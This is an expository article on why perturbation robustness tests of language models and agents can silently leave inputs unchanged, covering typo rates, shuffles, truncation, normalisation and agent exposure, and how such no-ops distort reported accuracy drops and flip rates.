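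Neither figure is a rate of silent no-ops, because Zhao and colleagues did not count them and none of their ten categories corresponds to them. The figures are shares of reported issues, not of evaluation runs, so they don't measure how often a run goes wrong. The categories also overlap in practice. The COMET fault fits the definition of a configuration error, but Zhao and colleagues use it to illustrate validation gaps. When two of the researchers assigned root causes independently, they agreed on 78% of the sample.

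Silent faults are also likely to be rare in such data, however common they are in practice, because people report only what they notice. One of the study's examples is a bug in lm-eval that gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores close to 1.0 on a set of summarisation tasks. A user discovered it by comparing the results with published ones. A near-perfect summarisation score is strange enough to prompt that comparison, while a small drop under typos is roughly what people expect.

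*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models and identified 15 recurring ways in which the evaluation procedure distorts scores. For example, one benchmark was set to stop replies at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered anything. Fixing this and related settings recovered 85.9 points. This audit also found no perturbation that the software recorded but didn't apply, but it had little opportunity to find one because the benchmarks measure knowledge and skill.

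Neither study therefore confirms a silent no-op in a robustness test of a text-only language model. This is weak evidence that such faults are rare, because neither study set out to find them and the issue trackers of individual perturbation tools may contain cases. In the confirmed example, LIBERO-PRO's rewording test, the lost perturbation was a sentence of ordinary text.

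## When does a working perturbation leave an input unchanged?

A bug-free perturbation can still leave an input unchanged, because the text may contain nothing to change or a random draw may return the original. The result is usually a partial no-op, since other questions in the benchmark change.

### Rules with nothing to change

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, presents a catalogue of 68 perturbations for text given to language models. Some, such as converting everything to capitals, change almost any text. Others need something specific to work on:

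| Perturbation | Example | What the text must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | "do not" becomes "don't" | A phrase that can contract |
| Number format | 1000 becomes 1,000 | A large whole number |
| British spelling | "color" becomes "colour" | An American spelling |
| Abbreviations | "e.g." becomes "for example" | A common abbreviation |
| Accent removal | "café" becomes "cafe" | An accented letter |
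| Emoji | A text emoticon becomes an emoji | An emoticon |

None of these would change the photosynthesis question or its answer options. A tool that breaks lines at 80 characters wouldn't either, since the question is only 50 characters long. Tran's synonym tool takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, so a word with no listed synonym presumably stays unchanged.

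How often a rule applies depends on the dataset. Adding thousands separators will change many questions about national budgets but few school problems about counting kiwis. Even in Tran's own test corpus, his edits to JSON schemas (formal descriptions of data) could change only one or two of the six texts.

A working perturbation can leave an input unchanged because the text already has the form it would produce. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) perturbed programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, to test a system that translates them into Java. One of their perturbations converts names to uppercase, which changes nothing if the programmer already wrote them that way.

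Such a no-op can also be hard to recognise, because the pipeline itself can change a program's formatting. To find the names, Ackerman and colleagues' software first converts some programs to a different layout, and converting them back can move line breaks or add a space after a comma. The final program might then differ from the original even though every name was already in capitals. To avoid this, the software compares the converted program just before and just after the perturbation, and returns the untouched original if the two match.

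The same thing can happen in a multiple-choice test when an evaluator moves every correct answer to position A to check whether a model favours the first option. Questions whose correct answer is already at A stay the same. If the benchmark has four options per question and spreads its correct answers evenly, these are a quarter of the questions. If the evaluator repeats the test for B, C and D, each question stays unchanged in exactly one of the four runs, so the average no-op share, q, is 25% even if the correct answers are spread unevenly.

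### Random draws that return the original

Suppose a tool shuffles k distinct answer options so that every order is equally likely. One of the k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1) is the original, so the chance that the shuffle leaves the order unchanged is 1/k!.

| Options | Possible orders | Chance of the original order | Expected unchanged questions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 500 |
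| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 167 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 8 |

Randomly shuffling two options leaves their order unchanged half the time, so a shuffle tests only about half of a yes/no benchmark. With four options, a shuffle rarely leaves the whole order unchanged, but the correct answer still stays in its original position a quarter of the time, since it is equally likely to land in any of the four. On those questions, the shuffle usually changes the input but does nothing useful for an evaluator who cares only about the position of the correct answer.

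The expected numbers are based on a fresh draw for every question. If the harness resets its random generator to the same seed each time, every four-option question is reordered in the same way. There is then a 1 in 24 chance that the whole run is a no-op, and otherwise every question changes. Resetting the generator is a reasonable way to make results reproducible, and Tran's library does it before every call, with a default seed of zero.

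Typos follow a different formula. Suppose a tool goes through a text of L characters and changes each one with probability p, independently of the others. Each character stays the same with probability 1 − p, so the whole text stays the same with probability (1 − p)^L. For p = 0.01:

| Length of text | Average number of typos | Chance of no typo at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 0.5 | 61% |
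| 100 characters | 1 | 37% |
| 200 characters | 2 | 13% |
| 400 characters | 4 | 2% |

A typo rate of 1% of characters would leave the 50-character photosynthesis question unchanged more often than not. For small p, the chance of no change is close to e^(−pL), so it depends almost entirely on pL, the average number of typos per text. An evaluator who wants fewer than 5% of texts to stay unchanged needs an average of about three typos per text.

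The real rate can also be lower than the stated one. If the tool replaces a letter with one chosen at random from all 26, it will sometimes choose the letter that was already there.

The formula also means that a low typo rate changes long questions much more often than short ones. If long questions are harder or come from particular subjects, the changed questions are not a representative sample of the benchmark.

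In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues partly guard against unchanged inputs by requiring their typo tool, by default, to perturb at least one word per text. They list no such minimum for their tool that inserts runs of spaces, which adds a run after each character with probability 0.1. If the draws are independent, a 50-character text stays unchanged only 0.5% of the time, but a 10-character text stays unchanged 35% of the time. A minimum also can't help when a text contains nothing the tool may change. Brittlebench keeps typos out of equations, so a question that is only an equation would presumably stay unchanged.

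### Paraphrases that copy the original

Early paraphrasing systems often couldn't reword a sentence. The system in *Learning to Paraphrase* (2003) reworded only 59 of 484 sentences, or 12.2%. Neural models produce output for almost any sentence, but that output may be a copy of the input. In *Learning to Paraphrase Sentences to Different Complexity Levels* (2023), a paraphraser built on the language model T5 copied its input 4.40% of the time, compared with 0.31% for the paraphrases in the test set.

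In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used newer models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to reword benchmark items for audits of other models. They asked for five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a more formal style, and African American English. Human annotators judged 4,452 of the paraphrases and found that both models could produce good ones, but quality varied among paraphrases of the same sentence.

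In the test by Chataigner and colleagues, each model proposes up to five paraphrases of a sentence, and automatic filters check whether each one follows the instruction, keeps the meaning and sounds natural. If none passes, the researchers keep the original sentence in the test. They disclose this rule, but a results table that counts the original sentence as paraphrased would contain a no-op.

Stricter filters make this fallback more likely. For the switch between active and passive voice, the filters rejected 28% of the paraphrases that human annotators had accepted.

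Looser filters don't solve the problem, because a verbatim copy keeps the original's meaning and sounds just as natural, so it does well on most tests of quality. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash to paraphrase mathematical questions, repeating the request until the paraphrase contained the same numbers as the original. A copy would pass that check on the first try. Tran used a language model to judge whether perturbed texts kept their meaning, but he also measured how much the wording had changed, because the judge would approve near-identical text too.

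A duplicate check catches an unchanged paraphrase only if it includes the original in the comparison. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), which uses paraphrases to mark training data, generates ten versions of each document and replaces any that match an earlier version. That rule allows one of the ten to be a copy of the original document.

A model may also refuse to paraphrase a question, and a harness that then falls back on the original would create a no-op. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports refusals for 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, or about 0.06% (the paper mistakenly gives 0.0004%), typically because of explicit language or content that triggered the model's safety training. Refusals could be much more common on a benchmark of offensive or dangerous requests than on a general one, and an evaluator may care most about whether rewording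 changes the answer to such requests.

### Changed shares in NL-Augmenter

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) gives an early systematic record of how often perturbations change their input. Volunteers submitted its 117 text "transformations" as code. For each transformation that contributors evaluated, the paper reports a transformation rate, the percentage of sentences it changed. This rate is the changed share, 1 − q, measured on the text rather than on the tokens the model receives.

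The evaluation used four datasets with one model each. The models for SST-2, which contains short sentences, and IMDB, which contains full film reviews, classify text as positive or negative. The QQP model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and the MNLI model decides how one sentence relates logically to another. Contributors perturbed a random 20% of each validation set. For QQP and MNLI, they perturbed only the first text in each pair.

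The paper groups the results by tags that describe each transformation. These are some of the groups, with the share of texts changed and, in brackets, the change in the score in points:

| Tag | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "RDF to text" (one evaluation) | 1% (0) | 2% (0) | 4% (0) | 21% (0) |
| "Robustness" (average) | 82% (−9.4) | 59% (−8.1) | 65% (−12.1) | 88% (−13.7) |
| Rule-based (average) | 65% (−9.2) | 61% (−6.3) | 64% (−8.1) | 79% (−6.5) |
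| Model-based (average) | 95% (−11.3) | 93% (−7.6) | 93% (−11.8) | 81% (−2.4) |

The "RDF to text" row shows that a flat score can be misleading without the rate beside it. The tag marks a transformation as useful for turning structured data into sentences, which none of these datasets involves. On SST-2, 99% of the sentences stayed the same, so failing on every changed sentence would have lowered the model's score by at most about one point. The zero change in score on IMDB is a little more informative, because a fifth of the reviews changed.

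The higher rate on IMDB probably reflects the length of the reviews. If a rule has a 1% chance of applying to a sentence, it has about a 21% chance of applying somewhere in a passage of 23 sentences. (An identical row under "table to text" is probably the same transformation with a second tag, so it shouldn't count as further evidence.)

Even transformations tagged for testing robustness changed, on average, only 59% of the texts in QQP and 88% in IMDB, so between 12% and 41% of the supposedly perturbed texts were the same as the originals. The average score drops include these texts, so they understate the effect on the texts that did change.

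On the three datasets with short texts, model-based transformations changed over 90% of texts, while rule-based ones changed less than two thirds. This is consistent with many rules having nothing to change. The gap almost disappears on the long IMDB reviews. But the two groups contain different kinds of perturbation, so the method of implementation may not fully explain the gap.

The published rates also need checking. One evaluation, tagged "addition", has a rate of 0 on SST-2, meaning that no sentence changed, but a score change of −94. The paper lists this model's original accuracy elsewhere as 94%, so its score would have fallen to zero, which is impossible if the model answered the same questions. On the other three datasets, the same evaluation changed 70% to 99% of texts and lowered the score by at most 4 points.

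One plausible explanation is that the SST-2 run failed and the rate and accuracy were both recorded as zero. Dhole and colleagues asked contributors to supply their own scores, which makes inconsistent entries more likely. Another row, in a different group, closely matches this evaluation on QQP and IMDB but lists both the rate and the score change on SST-2 as 0. If that row comes from the same failed run, readers could mistake the failure for perfect robustness in one table and total collapse in the other.

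### Ways to force a change

The simplest remedy for shuffling is to exclude the original order from the draw, but this can skew where the correct answers end up. With two options, the tool then always swaps them. If the correct answer is in position A in 60% of a benchmark's two-option questions, an ordinary shuffle would put it there about half the time. A forced swap puts it there in 40% of questions, which reverses the imbalance instead of removing it. With four options the distortion is much smaller, because the correct answer keeps its original position in 5 of the 23 remaining orders (21.7%) instead of 25%.

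For random edits, the tool can redraw until the text differs, but this raises the edit rate on short texts above the stated rate. At a typo rate of 1%, a 50-character question has 0.5 typos on average, but versions with at least one typo average about 1.27. Redrawing therefore raises the real rate for these questions to about 2.5% of characters, while the rate for a 400-character text stays close to 1%. Comparing short and long questions would then partly mean comparing high and low typo rates.

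Redrawing works only if each attempt uses new randomness. Ackerman and colleagues allow up to 30 attempts and deliberately don't reset the random generator between them. With Tran's library, repeating a call with the same text and seed returns the same output, so the caller has to change the seed. The same applies to paraphrasing models. Chataigner and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, to zero to make results reproducible. At that setting, a second request would probably produce the same copy of the input.

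A perturbation that removes comments will never change a program that has none. When a perturbation has no effect on a program, Ackerman and colleagues leave that case out and try a different perturbation, so every variant in their test set contains a real change. On average, 29% of these variants altered at least one of the measures they used to check the Java translation, and unchanged programs did not lower that figure.

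The drawback is that perturbations that apply more often also appear more often in the test. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that the mix reflects each method's ability to change the code, not how common such variations are in practice, and that some methods may never appear. The mix affects the overall result because some methods do more harm than others. Renaming variables was more likely to alter the translation than changing spaces or line breaks, so the same system could look less robust on a collection of programs where fewer of the milder perturbations applied. Ackerman and colleagues suggest trying rare perturbations first, which gives them more weight but makes the mix even less like ordinary use.

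An evaluator can instead keep the perturbation and select only the items to which it applies. This reduces q to zero, but the result then describes only those items. For example, questions that contain "do not" or "is not" all involve negation and may be harder than the rest. The original score must come from the same subset, or the evaluator will mistake a difference between questions for an effect of the perturbation. In the test that moves correct answers to position A, the excluded questions are those whose answer was already A. A model that favours A does unusually well on them, so its score on the remaining questions cannot fairly be compared with its original score on the whole benchmark. The subset may also be small. If only 30 of 1,000 questions qualify, one changed answer moves the score by more than three points.

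Whether to remove unchanged items depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. To estimate how much accuracy would fall if every user wrote contractions wherever possible, the evaluator would keep questions with nothing to contract, because those users would type them as before. To test whether contractions cause the model to make errors, the evaluator would remove those questions, because they provide no evidence and make the effect look smaller.

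## How can a change be made and then lost before the model reads it?

A perturbation can change the stored question and still never reach the model, because some later steps in the harness clean up or shorten the text and can remove the perturbation. Unlike the loader faults described earlier, this can happen even when every step works as its programmer intended.

### Clean-up steps that restore the original text

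In these constructed examples, a routine step turns the perturbed text back into what the model would have received anyway. (Dots stand for spaces.)

| Step | Original | Perturbed | What the model receives either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming of outer spaces | "carbon dioxide" | "··carbon dioxide·" | "carbon dioxide" |
| Unicode normalisation (NFKC) | "CO2" | "CO₂" | "CO2" |
| Lower-casing and accent removal | "café" | "CAFÉ" | "cafe" |

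Templates often trim spaces from the ends of a field, because stray spaces there are usually mistakes. Trimming undoes a perturbation that only pads the question, but removes only the outer spaces if the perturbation scatters them through the text. Brittlebench's space tool, for instance, leaves a 10-character text unchanged about 35% of the time. Trimming would raise that to 39%, because texts with spaces added only after the last character would also end up unchanged.

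Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to write the same thing. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to one form. NFC normalisation merges only true equivalents like these, while NFKC also replaces subscripts, full-width letters and similar variants with plain characters. NFC therefore leaves "CO₂" unchanged, while NFKC turns it into "CO2". Neither replaces a Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a" that looks identical to most readers, so a perturbation that swaps in look-alike letters from another alphabet survives normalisation.

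The "uncased" versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, convert text to lower case and remove accents. Two of the perturbations in Tran's catalogue, converting everything to capitals and removing accents, would therefore not change the input these models read. Most current language models keep capitals and accents, so the same perturbations would change their input. In a table comparing old and new models, an uncased BERT could look like the most robust model.

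A language model can also act as a clean-up step, for example in a product that rewrites each user's query before passing it on. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add typos to the test questions in *AgentRobustBench*, a benchmark for models that use software tools. They chose an older model, GPT-4o-mini, because they found that stronger models tended to correct typos silently or refuse to add any. If a model corrects typos even when asked to add them, a model that rewrites queries will probably correct most of the typos it receives.

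### Truncation

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and a harness may set a lower limit to save money. When a document is too long, the software cuts the end, the beginning or, in some cases, the middle. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens, the limit is 8,000, and the evaluator has changed a word at token 9,000. Truncation from the right removes the last 2,000 tokens, including the changed word, so the model receives the same text as before. Truncation from the left removes the first 2,000 tokens, so the model still receives the changed word, now at token 7,000 of its input.

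| Truncation | Tokens kept | Edit at 1,000 | Edit at 5,000 | Edit at 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 1–8,000 | Delivered | Delivered | Lost |
| From the left | 2,001–10,000 | Lost | Delivered | Delivered |
| From the middle | 1–4,000 and 6,001–10,000 | Delivered | Lost | Delivered |

If the evaluator places one edit at random in each document of this length, all three methods lose 20% of the edits. They lose none in documents under 8,000 tokens, so the no-ops occur only in the longest documents, where an evaluator might most want to know whether a small change matters.

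When the question comes after the document, truncation from the right is easy to notice because it removes the question too, and the score collapses. Truncation from the left leaves the question intact at the end of the prompt, so nothing looks wrong.

A perturbation that adds text can survive truncation and still invalidate the comparison. Suppose the evaluator inserts an irrelevant passage of 500 tokens near the start of the document, and the harness truncates from the right. The passage reaches the model but pushes 500 tokens of the original text past the limit. If the answer was in those tokens, the model will fail because the answer is missing, but the evaluator will conclude that the passage distracted it.

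Conversely, truncation in a log or a paper can make a real change look like a no-op. The appendix to AgentRobustBench prints shortened pairs of original and perturbed texts. In one pair, a request for a hospital appointment, the two excerpts are identical because the typos, "Jonh" and "Smmith", come after the point where the excerpts stop. An evaluator who compared only the first 200 characters of each prompt would wrongly report a no-op.

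### Small changes to images

Image files usually store the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and vision models usually take images of a fixed size. Saving a perturbed image therefore involves rounding and clipping, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Loading it for the model usually involves resizing. Any of these can erase a change, as some made-up numbers show:

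| Step | Original | Perturbation | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 120 | Add 0.3 | 120.3 | 120 |
| Clipping | 255 | Multiply by 1.2 | 306 | 255 |
| Averaging 16 pixels into one, then rounding | Sixteen pixels at 120 | Add 4 to one pixel | Average of 120.25 | 120 |

If the evaluator adds noise of less than half a brightness level to a stored image, rounding removes all of it, and the test is a no-op. Some code drops the fraction instead of rounding. Adding 0.9 to a pixel at 120 then does nothing, but subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 119, so noise that should leave the average brightness unchanged makes the image slightly darker.

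Clipping normally affects only the brightest parts of a picture, but it completely undoes the brightening of a scanned page in pure black and white. Multiplying every pixel by 1.2 leaves black at 0, and clipping returns white to 255.

The effect of resizing depends on the method. Averaging weakens an isolated change, and rounding may then erase it. A cruder method keeps one pixel out of every 16 and discards the rest, so a change to one random pixel, however large, has only a 1 in 16 chance of being kept.

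An evaluator can avoid all these losses by perturbing the image after preprocessing. This makes the test less realistic, because noise from an actual camera goes through preprocessing with the rest of the picture. If resizing removes the noise in the test, it may well remove camera noise in real use too.

### Nullified perturbations

Software researchers have studied the same effect in ordinary programs. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) ran ten Java programs about 2.9 million times, changing one value during each run by adding 1 to an integer or switching a true/false value. The output was still completely correct in 67.76% of the runs. They examined by hand some of the places in the code where changes were least likely to break the output, and sorted the reasons it stayed correct into seven groups.

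One group is the nullified perturbation, in which a later operation cancels a change to the program's state. For example, MD5 is a program that calculates a short fingerprint of a message, which it processes in blocks. To count the blocks, it adds 8 to the message's length, divides by 64, drops the remainder and adds 1. For a message of 100 characters, the total before dividing is 108. Increasing that total by 1 has no effect, because 108 and 109 both give 1 when divided by 64 with the remainder dropped. Increasing it by 200 gives 308, which yields 4, so the result is wrong.

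Whether an operation nullifies a change can depend on the input. In MD5, adding 1 matters when it brings the total to a multiple of 64, which would happen for about one message length in 64. Truncation nullifies an edit only in documents long enough to be cut, whereas lower-casing nullifies a switch to capitals on every item.

Danglot and colleagues also found programs that tolerated a change without cancelling it. Quicksort sorts a list by repeatedly picking an element, the pivot, and separating the smaller elements from the larger ones. When the choice of pivot was changed, the program used the new pivot and took different steps, but it still sorted the list correctly every time because any pivot works.

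Both programs give the right answer, but the equivalent cases in an AI evaluation mean different things. A model that reads "tske" and still answers "carbon dioxide" is like quicksort, and its answer is evidence of robustness. A tokeniser that turns capitals back into lower case is like the division in MD5, because it removes the change before the model reads it. Imagining a different model in the same place can help tell the two cases apart. Every model will pass if the change is cancelled before the model, but another model might fail if the tested one received the change and was unaffected by it.

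This line is partly a convention. If we count the tokeniser as part of the system, the claim "this system ignores capitals" is true of an uncased BERT. But that was true before anyone ran the test, and the test doesn't show what the network has learned. If the harness removes the change, even the claim about the system may be wrong. Results from a harness that trims spaces or cuts documents at 8,000 tokens don't show how a product without those steps would behave.

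### Agents choose what they read

An agent is a model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that opens files, and uses the result to select its next step. Its delivered input is everything it receives during the run, and much of that depends on its own actions. An evaluator can tell whether a change to an ordinary benchmark question is a no-op without calling the model, but this is often impossible for an agent, because the same altered file may reach one model and not another.

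Suppose an evaluator asks an agent for a company's revenue and changes the figure in a spreadsheet from $40 million to $400 million, but the correct figure also appears in the annual report. An agent that opens only the report will answer correctly. The log accurately records the change to the spreadsheet, but the agent received the same input it would have received without the change. An agent that opens the spreadsheet may still miss the changed figure, since it might search for something else or use a tool that returns only the first hundred lines.

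AgentRobustBench uses a simple method to control whether the model sees a perturbation. Sixteen of its 22 kinds of perturbation change the user's question or the list of available tools, which the model receives at the start. The other six, which Zhou and colleagues call transition perturbations, imitate a failing service. When the model makes its first tool call, the harness returns an error message, such as a timeout, instead of the real result. The model then gets another turn, and the scorer checks whether it makes a correct call.

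They inject the error every time, always at the first call, so that every model receives it at the same step. Otherwise, the results would mix up how well a model handles errors with how often it receives them. For example, if each tool call had a 10% chance of failing, a model that makes two calls per task would receive an error in 19% of runs, and one that makes twenty would receive one in 88%. If the error came at the third call, a model that always finishes in two would never reach it and would get a perfect robustness score.

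The error reaches the model only if the model makes that first call. If it answers in plain text instead, the harness has nothing to intercept. Since every task requires a tool call, such a run would probably fail with or without the perturbation. It would therefore add nothing to the measured drop, and the benchmark would somewhat understate the harm to models that often answer without calling a tool.

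Some replies suggest that the errors did reach the models. One small model, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, failed 808 of its transition tests, and in 380 of these it made no further tool call. It often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed and the user should try again later, which it is unlikely to have written without receiving the error. Across all 21 models, transition perturbations lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points on average, while changes to the wording of questions and tool descriptions lowered it by less than 5.

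This design tests only errors at the beginning. An agent may handle a timeout well on its first call but badly on its tenth, after it has changed half the files. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are harder to inject cleanly in longer tasks.

### Exposure in AgentPerturb

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks, including investment banking and corporate law. To make sure the agent would see the changes, they altered only inputs "directly available to an agent during interaction": the user's request, the procedure for the task, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the tools. For each, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. The software attaches the procedure to the end of the request, puts the earlier conversation above the request and edits the list of tools, so the agent receives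 all these changes without having to open a file.

The average score of ten models fell by 21.8% on one set of tasks and 26.4% on the other, relative to their scores without perturbations. These figures don't cover wrong numbers in files or search results, which an agent may be more likely to encounter in practice.

Before each run, a separate language model checks that only the declared input has changed, that the goal is the same, and that the agent can still complete the task. This checks the prepared task, not what the agent later receives. Xu and colleagues don't report a record of what reached the agent in each run, and a later step could still remove a change. For the DeepSeek models, for example, a guard keeps each request within 128,000 tokens. If the guard drops the oldest text, a long run could lose the earlier conversation, which is at the top. The agent would still have read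 that conversation in its first requests, so with agents it also matters when a change was present.

An evaluator can't rely on the agent to report a change either. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the original. The agent never mentioned a possible problem in 27 of these runs, and it did not suggest in any of the 30 that someone had altered its input.

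In one of their cases, the result depends on what the agent chooses to read. The task is to calculate the value an acquisition creates, in millions of dollars. The correct calculation is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6, where 17.1 and 4.5 are the valuation multiples of the buyer and the target, and 466 is a measure of the target's earnings. The perturbation deletes the 17.1 from notes in the earlier conversation. The number still appears twice in a slide deck, but the agent searches the deck only for the earnings figure. It then calculates 4.5 × 466 and answers 2,097.

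Here the agent saw the perturbation but not the information that would have repaired the damage. Suppose the evaluator had instead left the notes intact and changed the 17.1 in the deck. The agent would have had the right number in the notes and no reason to look it up in the deck. It could easily have never read the altered number, and the run would have counted as a pass.

### Is an unread change a failed test?

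Whether to count a run in which the agent never opened the file containing the wrong figure depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, as with questions that contain nothing to contract. The run provides no evidence of how well the agent recognises errors. But it should count towards an estimate of how often a wrong figure in the folder would spoil the work, because the agent would presumably leave the file unopened in real use too.

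The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A opens the altered spreadsheet in 90% of runs and accepts the wrong figure in 20% of those, so it gives a wrong answer in 18% of all runs. Agent B opens the spreadsheet in only 30% of runs but accepts the wrong figure in half of those, so it gives a wrong answer in 15% of all runs. B does slightly better overall even though it is much worse at spotting the error. If the wrong figure were in a file that both agents had to read, B would give wrong answers far more often than A.

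Drug researchers face a similar choice when patients don't take their pills. An intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone assigned to the drug, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the instructions. Patients who take every pill may differ from the others in ways that affect their health, which can bias the per-protocol analysis even though it seems like a purer test of the drug. Similarly, an agent may open more files when a task is hard, so the runs in which it read the altered file may be the ones with harder tasks, and some of its failures there may have nothing to do with the alteration.

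In other cases, the test should catch an agent's failure to read. Xu and colleagues reasonably count the acquisition run as a failure, since a careful agent would have noticed that a number was missing and either looked in the deck or asked the user. It would make much less sense to praise an agent for resisting a false figure in a spreadsheet it never opened.

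## How far do unchanged inputs distort the result, and what should be reported?

Suppose a perturbation changes only 600 of 1,000 questions, and the model's accuracy on those 600 falls from 75% to 65%. The other 400 are unchanged, so its accuracy on them stays at 91%, apart from random variation. Accuracy over the whole benchmark falls from 81.4% to 75.4%. The evaluator reports a drop of 6 points, although the perturbation lowered accuracy by 10 points on the questions it changed.

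In general, if accuracy falls by d on the changed items and q is the no-op share, then

expected observed fall = (1 − q) × d + q × 0 = (1 − q)d.

In the example, 0.6 × 10 = 6. The expected change in accuracy on the 400 questions is zero even for a model that samples its replies, although such a model may answer some of them differently the second time.

An evaluator who knows q can reverse the calculation and recover d as 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. Without q, a fall of 6 points could mean a mild perturbation that changed every item, or one that changed only a tenth of them and lowered scores on those by 60 points. Dividing also magnifies the uncertainty. If the plausible range for the observed fall is 4 to 8 points, the range for d is 6.7 to 13.3. When q is 1, the calculation requires dividing by zero, and d can't be estimated because the run contains no information about it.

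The same dilution affects scores averaged over several wordings of each question. *Position* (2025), a paper on drawing conclusions from AI evaluations, compares performance on the original phrasing with the mean over alternative phrasings. If three rewordings each lower the model's score by 10 points and a fourth is a copy of the original, the gap is 7.5 points instead of 10.

### Counting changed answers

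Even when every input changed, average accuracy can hide an effect that a flip rate would show, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones cancel out. Tran gives an example from a study still in progress, in which swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left accuracy almost the same on every model but changed around fifty answers on each.

But if the model samples its replies, some of the flips are random. Write φ for the flip rate on changed items and φ₀ for the re-run baseline, the flip rate between two runs on identical inputs. Then

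expected observed flip rate = (1 − q)φ + qφ₀.

With φ = 12%, φ₀ = 3% and q = 0.4, the model changes its answer on 72 of the 600 changed questions and 12 of the 400 unchanged ones. That is 84 out of 1,000, or 8.4%. If the perturbation changes none of the questions, the rate is 3%. An evaluator might present this as "97% consistent under typos", although it only measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice.

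Subtracting φ₀ from both sides gives a more useful form:

observed flip rate − φ₀ = (1 − q)(φ − φ₀).

Here 5.4 = 0.6 × 9. Unchanged inputs shrink the number of flips above the baseline by the same factor as they shrink the fall in accuracy, but the evaluator must measure the baseline with the same model and settings to see this. Strictly, φ₀ should come from the items that stayed unchanged, since a model probably changes its answers less often on easy questions than on hard ones.

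For some scoring methods, the baseline is close to zero. Tran scored fixed answer options by their probability, without sampling, so nearly all of the fifty changed answers should be due to the changed words.

A flip can be an improvement. In the COBOL study by Ackerman and colleagues, one perturbation often changed whether the Java translation could be parsed, and most of those changes were from unparsable to parsable. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that always picks option A never flips when the evaluator rewords the question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that accuracy and consistency across paraphrases were negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51) and positively correlated among larger ones (0.79). A flip rate therefore needs to be reported with the accuracy figures.

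### When a no-op makes a model look fragile

Some benchmarks count an item as correct only if the model gets it right in every version. A no-op can lower this worst-case score.

Suppose a model that samples its replies has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly. The evaluator means to test five versions of each question and counts an item as correct only if all five answers are correct, but the five prompts are identical. If the runs are independent, the expected score falls from 95% to 0.95⁵, or about 77%, with no change in the input.

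This assumes that the model is equally likely to get every item wrong. If it always gets the same 95% of items right and the rest wrong, five runs still score 95%. Real models are somewhere in between. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six datasets in 24 configurations and counted an item as robust only if all 24 answers agreed. On IMDB film reviews, where the models' accuracy was 95% to 97%, they gave the same answer in all 24 configurations on 81% to 94% of items. If the errors had been random, the figure would have been 33% to 54%. The errors evidently cluster on particular items, so an evaluator can't work out the effect of sampling from accuracy alone. To measure it, the evaluator needs to run the original prompt as many times as there are versions and score those runs by the same rule.

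Such a baseline would help in interpreting this study too. Some of the 24 configurations change the sampling temperature but not the input. These are declared settings, not silent no-ops, but they can lower the agreement score even when the model isn't sensitive to wording. On the yes/no benchmark BoolQ, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found robustness of 78% for gpt-oss-120b and 56% for gpt-oss-20b, although the two models' accuracy differed by only one point. Part of the robustness gap could reflect how much each model varies from run to run.

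HELM's worst-case measure is milder. Liang and colleagues take the lowest score for each item over all versions, then average these minimums. The versions always include the original, so the robustness score can never exceed the accuracy. If a perturbation breaks 25 answers out of 1,000 and repairs 25 others, average accuracy stays the same, but HELM's robustness score is 2.5 points lower.

HELM's core runs use only one perturbed version, so the minimum is over two answers. Under the assumptions above, a no-op would lower the score from 95% to about 90%.

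That one version is a composite, which converts the text to lower case, contracts phrases, tries to misspell each word with probability 0.1, and varies the spaces. Almost any question contains a capital letter or a space, so the composite will rarely be a no-op, but its individual parts can be. In the photosynthesis question, it changes "Which" to "which", has no phrases to contract, and leaves all eight words correctly spelled at least 43% of the time (0.9⁸, and more in practice because some words have no listed misspelling). A check on the final text would count the item as changed even if the item did not test misspelling.

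Brittlebench looks for the worst perturbation instead of the worst answer to each item. Romanou and colleagues sort perturbations into groups, find the one in each group with the lowest accuracy over a whole benchmark, and report the drop from the original accuracy. Random variation affects this measure much less because it largely averages out over a run. If five identical runs on 1,000 items each had an expected accuracy of 95%, the lowest would average only about 0.8 points below that. But the measure can hide a no-op completely. If a group contains three paraphrasing methods and one leaves the inputs unchanged, the reported drop will normally come from one of the other two.

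Brittlebench also has a "brittleness" score, the share of the variation in correctness that occurs between versions of the same item. Sampling also produces such variation between identical prompts. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they say they cannot separate sampling variation from the effect of the perturbations, and they treat their estimate as an upper bound on that effect.

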